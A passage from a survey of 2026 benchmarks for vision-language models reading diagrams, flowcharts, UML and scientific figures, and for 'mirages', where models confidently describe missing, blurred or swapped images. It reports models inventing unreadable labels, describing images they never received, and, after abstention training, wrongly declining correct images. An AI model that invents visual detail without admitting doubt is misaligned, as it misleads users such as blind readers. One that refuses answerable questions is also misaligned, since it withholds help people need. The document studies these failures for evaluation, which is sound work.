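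Asking which two nodes an arrow connects does not test whether a model can read the arrow's direction. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately on synthetic diagrams with five nodes, each labelled with a single letter. Qwen3-VL-8B was 81.2% accurate at judging whether an arrow joined two nodes, but only 53.9% accurate at judging its direction, where guessing would score 50%. It was also close to guessing (55.9%) on whether a chain of several arrows led from one node to another.

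The team then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations and found that they could recover the direction better than chance, so some of the information is present in the model but doesn't reach its answer. Evaluators should score connection and direction separately, because a metric that gives full credit for naming the right pair would rate this model well even if its descriptions reversed many of the arrows.

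### Flowcharts converted into code

Several studies ask models to convert a flowchart into Mermaid, a simple language for writing diagrams as text, because a program can't easily extract the arrows from a free-text description. The program then compares the boxes and arrows in the model's Mermaid output with those in a correct version.

*EdgeFlow* (Dou, Hassani and Wei, 2026) did this with 52 flowcharts from Huawei's internal requirements documents, which averaged 11 boxes and 12 arrows. Many of the flowcharts were noisy or used non-standard symbols. The team also tried giving the model a second image that showed only the outlines and lines. The table shows F1 scores for Qwen3-VL-32B. A "route" is a complete sequence of boxes from a starting point to an end point, with each loop followed once.

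| Flowcharts | Boxes | Arrows | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 63.8% | 48.9% | 18.3% |
| Industrial, with outline image | 81.2% | 65.9% | 29.4% |
| Clean synthetic | 91.7% | 88.9% | not reported |

Routes score lowest because one wrong box or arrow makes every route through it wrong. The ticket gate has two routes to the bus, one direct and one through the warning and the top-up. The faulty description conveys only the direct route, so it covers 50% of the routes and 67% of the arrows. Routes matter most to someone who has to follow the procedure, and the engineers at Huawei use them to write tests.

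The scoring rule Dou and colleagues use could by itself explain why models score lower on arrows than on boxes. They take this gap as evidence that models read text well but misperceive connections. The rule counts an arrow as right only if the labels of both its boxes exactly match the correct version. If a model gets 64% of labels right and its errors are independent, both labels will be right for only 41% of arrows, even if it never misreads a connection. The measured score for arrows is higher than 41%. To test whether a model misreads arrows, an evaluator should first match up the boxes, allowing for small spelling mistakes, and then score the arrows between them.

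The size of the gap also depends on the diagrams. *Flowchart2Mermaid* (2025) found a small but consistent gap between boxes and connections. It describes the conversions by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as nearly lossless. It also found that text similarity could hide important structural errors in GPT-4o mini's output, much as BLEU does in the ticket gate example.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChartArena*, allow for near misses. Their program pairs the boxes and arrows in the model's output with the most similar ones in the correct version. The similarity of two arrows is the average of three comparisons: their starting boxes, their end boxes and their own labels. If neither arrow has a label, the third comparison counts as perfect. The program adds up the similarities for boxes and for arrows, divides each total by the larger of the two counts, and combines the results:

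score = 0.4 × box score + 0.6 × arrow score

Under the strictest setting, which accepts only identical items, the description of the ticket gate would score 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.80. The main results use a lenient setting, which accepts any pair with a similarity of at least 0.6. The false arrow from "top up" to "show warning" then matches the omitted arrow from "top up" to "check balance", because both start at the same box and neither has a label. Their similarity is about 0.77, so the description gets most of the credit for the arrow it omitted, and its total score rises to about 0.88.

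Even so, models often do poorly on this benchmark. *ChartArena* scores each model by the share of flowcharts that reach a threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average across all types of chart, got 65.6% on English flowcharts and 63.1% on Chinese ones, and GPT-5 got 58.1% and 35.3%. Models rarely reproduce a flowchart exactly. Seed2.0 Pro did so for at most 5.3% of flowcharts in any of five output languages. Two-thirds of the images are photographs of printed or hand-drawn charts, so the test is harder than it would be with most digital documents.

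Scores also depend on which diagram language the model writes in. Seed2.0 Pro scored 62.0% in one language and 33.8% in another on the same flowcharts. These tests therefore partly measure how well a model writes code, and a model that writes the code poorly might still describe the flowchart correctly in English.

All of these scores require a correct version of the diagram. *An Online Reference-Free Evaluation Framework for Flowchart Image-to-Code Generation* (2026) avoids this requirement by using text recognition to list the labels in the image. This method can reveal a missing box but not a missing arrow, so it would find nothing missing from the description of the ticket gate.

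### Familiar and altered diagrams

A model can often guess what a diagram shows. It could have learned from almost any text about ecosystems that foxes eat rabbits and rabbits eat grass, so a correct description of that food chain is weak evidence that the model read the arrows.

To test how much models rely on such knowledge, Hou and colleagues generated another set of synthetic diagrams with arrows only between things with related names. Average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 70.9% on questions about which pair was connected. It barely changed (52.6% to 53.3%) on questions about how many things were connected to a given one, probably because knowing which things go together doesn't reveal how many arrows someone has drawn.

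They also altered a real food web and showed it to GPT-4o. With all the arrows removed, the model still named the usual predator and gave the same number of food chains as before. It did the same when random arrows replaced the originals. Naming the predator in a web without arrows is a hallucination by the standard of faithfulness, even though the answer is true in nature. The test used one diagram, one model and two questions, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

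*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. UML is a standard notation for software design, in which an arrow from "Dog" to "Animal" can mean that a dog is a kind of animal. The researchers generated 6,000 familiar diagrams with two boxes and paired each with a copy that differed only in the arrow's direction. Models had to say whether a stated relation held in the diagram. The prompt explained the symbols and told the models to ignore outside knowledge.

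| Model | Familiar | Arrow reversed | Three boxes, both arrows reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, average of four sizes | 59.2% | 18.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3, average of four sizes | 79.0% | 52.6% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.0% | 88.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 91.1% | 86.1% |

A low score on the reversed diagrams could also mean that a model can't read arrows at all. As a control, Cheng and colleagues replaced the names with initials, so that "Dog" became "D". Three of the four InternVL3.5 models scored below 50% on these diagrams, so their failures on the reversed diagrams are weak evidence that they relied on background knowledge. Among the four open models that could read both the names and the arrows, reversing the arrow still lowered accuracy by 33 points. Enlarging the images did not reduce the drop for the open models.

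GPT-5.4 scored no lower when the arrow in a two-box diagram was reversed, so these models do not inevitably rely on background knowledge. Cheng and colleagues attribute its lower score with three boxes to the return of this bias, but the drop is harder to interpret because they give no separate score for familiar three-box diagrams. Across all ten models, diagrams with one familiar arrow and one reversed arrow were about as hard as those with two reversed arrows (33.5% against 34.2%), so much of the difficulty may come from the extra box.

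The same bias affects counting in pictures. *CounterCount* (2026) changed how many times a feature appeared in pictures of familiar subjects. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, while people still answered almost perfectly. Most of the models' wrong answers gave the usual number.

Altered diagrams are therefore a better test of reading than familiar ones. Evaluators also need invented diagrams to test whether a model can follow arrows when its knowledge neither helps nor misleads it. *FlowLearn* (2024) generated flowcharts with nonsense labels, including one in which "pythagoreanly" points to "pennames vesuviate". A more drastic check is to withhold the picture and count the questions a model still answers correctly.

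### Free-form descriptions and alt text

Most of this evidence comes from questions or code, and descriptions may contain different errors. A question directs the model to a particular arrow, but a model writing a description can skip arrows it can't read or fill them in from background knowledge. When describing photographs, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned objects that it correctly identified as absent when asked about them, so good answers about arrows do not guarantee a good description.

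Some benchmarks require free-text descriptions. *FlowLearn* includes a task in which the model must describe a flowchart's boxes and arrows as drawn. The images in *PerceptionRubrics* include scientific diagrams, but its scores are for whole descriptions rather than individual arrows.

Research on accessibility has concentrated on charts. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (Cardia, Angileri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI descriptions of scientific and technical images for blind and low-vision people. Some covered diagrams, such as the Krebs cycle in biochemistry, but most of the large datasets contained only charts. The survey also found that studies relied heavily on BLEU and other overlap metrics, whose scores barely change when a description reverses the direction of an arrow.

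In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2026), twelve people who prepare alt text for students described 16 figures from papers on human-computer interaction, with and without ChatGPT-4o. Eleven experts in the field rated the descriptions and preferred those written with AI. The writers also worked faster and felt more confident with AI, but they did little to check its output.

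That is encouraging evidence about overall quality, but it doesn't show that the AI-assisted texts described the connections correctly. The figures ranged from simple bar charts to complex system diagrams, and a rating of the whole text can't show whether it reversed an arrow. A more direct test would be to ask models to describe both versions of each pair of UML diagrams, then count how often the description changes when the arrow does.

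## Unreadable and missing images: SciFigBench and MIRAGE

As with diagrams, a correct description of a photograph or chart doesn't prove that the model read the picture. A model that writes "route 14" for a photograph of a bus stop may have read the sign, copied the number from nearby text or guessed, and the caption gets the same score in each case. To tell these cases apart, evaluators can hide a detail in the image, swap the image for another or remove the image entirely.

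### How SciFigBench scores a description

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* introduced the SciFigBench benchmark in August 2026. It contains 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from 187 scientific papers. Trained annotators wrote an expert description of each figure, and eight models described the same figures.

GPT-4o, the judge, works through a checklist of 11 to 15 items, depending on the type of chart. The items include axis labels, legend entries and value ranges. The judge marks whether the description covers each item and gets it right, and a program converts the faults into penalties. A major error or omission costs 5 points and a minor one costs 2, while unclear writing costs half as much. The score is:

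score = max(0, 100 − 100 × P ÷ (5 × N))

P is the total penalty and N is the number of checklist items. The checklist for a bar chart has 14 items. Suppose a description misreads an important value (5 points), gets a minor colour wrong (2) and leaves out a minor detail (2). P is 9, so the score is 100 − 900 ÷ 70, or 87.1.

GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 91.6, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.2. For a bar chart, a score of 91.6 means about six penalty points, or slightly more than one major error.

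### Blurred labels

The team then blurred one piece of text in each figure and asked the models about it, without mentioning the change. People confirmed each choice of text, which was one of two kinds:

- unrecoverable: nothing else in the figure reveals the text, such as the name of one dataset under a group of bars (228 figures);
- inferable: the rest of the figure reveals it, such as the number above a bar whose height the reader can compare with the axis (215 figures).

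A model should report an unrecoverable label as unreadable, but it can reasonably work out an inferable one. The judge recorded separately whether each response reported a problem and whether it gave a specific answer, because a response can do both ("The label is blurred but appears to be X").

When asked about unrecoverable labels, GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases and expressed uncertainty in 8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. For one blurred chart label, "Academic Funding", GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that isn't in the chart.

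| Model | Description score | Admitted uncertainty when asked | Admitted uncertainty in a description | Inferable labels: answers correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8% | 23% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 15% | 13% | 29% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5% | 2% | 15% |

The last column shows that GPT-5.2 can often work out a label from context. For unrecoverable labels, only 5% to 14% of the models' specific answers were correct. If a model sounds confident in both situations, readers can't tell whether it inferred the label or made it up.

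GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty more often when it described the whole figure than when it answered a question about the label. Unlike a request for a description, a question such as "What label appears in the second legend entry?" implies that the label is legible. Describing the figure is closer to writing alt text, although a model can leave an unreadable label out of its description.

The description score does little to reward models for reporting that a label is blurred. The expert descriptions cover the original figures, and a major omission lowers the score as much as a major error. If the judge treats "the label is unreadable" as an omission, a model that reports this loses as many points as one that invents a wrong label, while a model that guesses the label correctly loses none.

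Across the eight models, those that wrote better descriptions tended to admit uncertainty more often (a Spearman correlation of 0.83). GPT-5.2 was an exception, and a developer who looked only at description scores would have chosen it.

### False captions and tilted figures

For 100 figures, the team supplied captions that were mostly true but contained two or three false claims, such as a value off by 20% to 40%. For each false claim a description addressed, the judge decided whether the description followed the image or the caption. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both followed the image 89% of the time. Qwen3-VL-235B did so 54% of the time and Phi-4 Multimodal 5%.

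Yet Phi-4 Multimodal's description score was 61.7 with the false captions and 62.2 with the original ones. The false claims were about secondary details, and the captions still gave true information about the axes and categories. A high or stable score therefore doesn't show that a model checks the caption against the image. This matters for images on web pages, where a model may receive the surrounding text along with the picture.

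SciFigBench also tested the models on questions with false premises, such as one about a benchmark line the chart did not have. On a scale from 0 (accepts the premise) to 1 (rejects it), Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.91 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.81 across three types of question. These scores look much better than GPT-5's in ChartHal, but SciFigBench, unlike ChartHal, instructed models to say clearly if a question was about something not in the figure.

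Tilting the figures by 15 degrees lowered every model's description score by 15 to 22 points. GPT-5.2 fell to 70.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 72.0, mainly because they left things out, attached labels to the wrong elements or misdescribed the chart's structure. A person can easily read a chart at that angle, and photographs of printed pages are often tilted. Adding random visual noise barely changed the scores.

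### The SciFigBench judge and human raters

Three people scored 120 descriptions by four of the models. When two of them scored the same description, they agreed closely (chance-corrected agreement of 0.91). The judge agreed with them less closely. Its scores for individual descriptions had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with theirs and were 15 points lower on average.

The judge was also poor at noticing invented content. People marked it in 30 of the 120 descriptions, and the judge marked it in only two of those 30. The judge may have recorded some of the other cases as a different type of error, such as a wrong value.

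For GPT-5.2, the judge's scores were 25.6 points below people's. Since the maximum score is 100, the judge's average on these descriptions was at most 74.4, far below the 91.6 in the main results. The human check must therefore have used unusually difficult figures or a different scoring setup. It also left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't confirm GPT-5.2's lead of 1.4 points. Moderate errors by the judge couldn't explain a difference in admitted uncertainty as large as 8% against 71%, but people should still check a sample of those labels.

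### MIRAGE: images that the models never received

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the image altogether. They define a mirage as an answer that describes a non-existent image without any sign of doubt. An ordinary hallucination, by contrast, adds a false detail to the description of a real image.

The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models received only the text. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

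Some answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. A user could spot the problem by comparing the two answers, but normally sees only one.

Asadi and colleagues report that these descriptions were indistinguishable from descriptions of real images. They base this on their own observation rather than a blind test, but it is plausible because a convincing description of a kidney slide would fit some real slide. An evaluator who reads only the text therefore can't detect a mirage. A model's written reasoning doesn't prove that it used an image either, since the models also produced reasoning about visual details that did not exist.

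### Correct answers without the image

A mirage can even lead to the right answer. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without them. The table shows results for two of the models, partly calculated from the published counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | GPT-5.1, no images | GPT-5.1, with images | Gemini 3 Pro, no images | Gemini 3 Pro, with images |
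|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 37.9% | 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 44.6% | 81.0% |

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images overstates the problem, because random guessing also gets some answers right. If we subtract the 20% expected from guessing on MicroVQA from each score, GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its accuracy without images and Gemini 3 Pro kept 25%. The table also conflicts with the claim in *Mirage* that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than from adding the images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and adding them raised its score by 36.7 points.

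Even so, these models answered many questions about pictures from the wording alone. In a more extreme test, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models they tested and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It must have learned patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers.

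As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in the three benchmarks above and changed the models' ranking on two of them. But many of the deletions are due to luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The filter also makes accuracy on the remaining questions hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what was left of MicroVQA, worse than random guessing, probably because the filter had kept questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer.

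*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) used a milder filter for its questions about pictures from the Middle East and North Africa. It deleted a question only if two models both answered it correctly without the image, which made it much less likely that a question was deleted because of a lucky guess. It also paired each true statement about a picture with two plausible false ones. Gemma-3-27B accepted 93% of the true statements in Modern Standard Arabic, but in 30% of those cases it also accepted at least one of the false statements. Pairing statements this way detects a model that agrees with anything plausible, without any change to the picture.

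### Does the prompt invite the behaviour?

These tests could be considered unfair because a question such as "What is the license plate number shown?" implies that there is an image, and a model that follows instructions may answer as if there were one. Asadi and colleagues went further in their study of medical mirages, telling Gemini 3 Pro that the message had one image attached and asking for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its answers leaned towards disease and often included urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma.

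The wording of the prompt affects how often models produce mirages. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The same models noticed missing images more often in their ordinary chat applications than through the interfaces that developers use. This was no longer true when the prompt said it had an attachment. Evaluators should therefore report both the model and the prompt with any mirage rate.

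The behaviour can still cause harm despite this objection. A program that writes alt text sends the same request for every picture, even when an upload fails. The request then implies that an image exists, just as the test questions do, and the reader can't see that the image is missing.

Telling the model that the image is missing does not make a better control either. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. An evaluator who uses this prompt to find questions answerable from text will therefore miss some of them. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it assumes that an image is present. It is better to remove the image and leave the prompt unchanged.

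### Blank and swapped images

An evaluator can partly avoid the objection by sending a real but useless image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, 2026) paired each question with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different field. They also trained models to decline to answer when shown any of the last three. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if each useless image supported the question, and how often it wrongly declined to answer when shown the correct image.

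| Extra training | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different field | Declined a correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| All four kinds of input | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

A blank image is not enough as a control, because the model in the second row recognised every black image but accepted nearly all the wrong ones. Wrong images of the same kind as the original are the hardest test. They are also the hardest to score, because the substitute may happen to show what the question asks about. Two people disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to such images, compared with 13 of 140 for black ones.

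The choice of judge also strongly affects these rates. Ahmed and colleagues compared two judges with human labels on 420 responses. One judge received a caption of the image the model had seen, and human labels confirmed 60% of the responses it marked as mirages. The other received only the response and used the instructions from *Mirage* with a smaller judge model. Human labels confirmed 48% of the mirages it marked. Without the caption, this judge can't detect when a response correctly describes the wrong image. Phantom-0 doesn't have this problem because it contains no images.

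Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested newer models on the same four kinds of input, using a judge that read only the response. Their published rates use all inputs as the denominator, including the correct images. As shares of the useless images alone, the rates are:

| Model | Answered without expressing doubt | Accepted the image when asked to classify it |
|---|---|---|
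| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |

For the last column, the prompt told the model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank as well as answer the question. These models can therefore recognise most useless images but rarely mention the problem under an ordinary prompt. The figures in the first column are probably too high. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same method gives 98%, while Ahmed and colleagues found 45% on similar questions with the judge that knew what the image showed. It is also unclear which versions Miah and colleagues tested, because one of their other tables lists Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4.

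Some later models may handle missing information better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on prompts with missing context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.8%. Those prompts were not specific to images, so the result doesn't show how either model would respond to a failed upload.

### Mirage Probes: looking inside the model

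A model might also ignore an image that it did receive, and its answer alone would not reveal this. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to detect such cases from the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question about an image, both with the image and without it.
2. Label the answer with the image "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image. Label it "not mirage-like" if, without the image, the model says that it can't answer.
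3. Rephrase the question four times and look for pairs about the same image with different labels.
4. Train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the label from the model's activations when the image is present.

The probes predicted the labels better than chance, though not reliably. Across three benchmarks combined, a probe on the models' main internal pathway was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers reached 65% and 52%, so the activations seem to contain some information that the wording doesn't.

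A second type of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and its accuracy was 92% and 77%. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the image is present, because the labels come from how the model responds without the image and this probe receives information from that run.

The labels are the main weakness. A model may give the same answer with and without an X-ray because it ignored the X-ray, or because it read the X-ray and found what it would have guessed anyway. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are only a proxy. They also hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model forms an internal representation of a false image and one in which it answers from patterns in the text. To test this, researchers would need to change the relevant activations and check whether the answers change as predicted.

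For now, comparing outputs is more practical, and works for models whose activations are not public. An evaluator can generate one description from the correct image and another from a substitute, then look for claims that appear in both. A repeated claim may still be true, since most photographs of bus stops show people waiting. But if the description gives the same route number when the sign changes, the model did not read the number from the sign.

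### Scoring admissions of uncertainty

Most of the metrics in earlier sections have no category for a caption that admits something is unreadable. Suppose rain has smeared the bus stop's sign so that nobody can read the route number, but the checklist still gives it as 14. The table shows how a judge following *CAPEval*'s rules would probably label four captions, and what a reader would need to know instead.

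| What the caption says about the route number | Probable *CAPEval* label | More useful label |
|---|---|---|
| It is 14. | Yes (correct) | Unsupported, correct by luck |
| It is 41. | No (incorrect) | Unsupported and wrong |
| It is too smeared to read. | Not mentioned | Correct admission |
| Nothing | Not mentioned | Silent omission |

The last two captions get the same label, but only the first of them lets a blind passenger know to take another photograph or ask someone. To score this properly, the evaluator has to know which details are unreadable, which is easiest if they are blurred deliberately, as in SciFigBench.

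Evaluators also have to measure how often a model declines when it could have answered, because a model that always declined would produce no mirages. Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when unsure reduced mirages to 7%, but it then declined to answer for about 38% of the correct images. Having it first decide whether the image supported the question cut mirages to 0.8% but raised wrongful refusals to 71%. SciFigBench has no matching test with readable labels, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score on clear figures suggests that the model seldom declines without reason.

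Details that can be inferred need a different rule, because refusing to answer withholds something the reader could use. The best description gives the inference and its basis, such as "the number above the bar is blurred, but judging by the axis it is about 40". An evaluator can record the admission that a detail is unreadable separately from the inferred answer, check whether the answer is right, and give credit for each.
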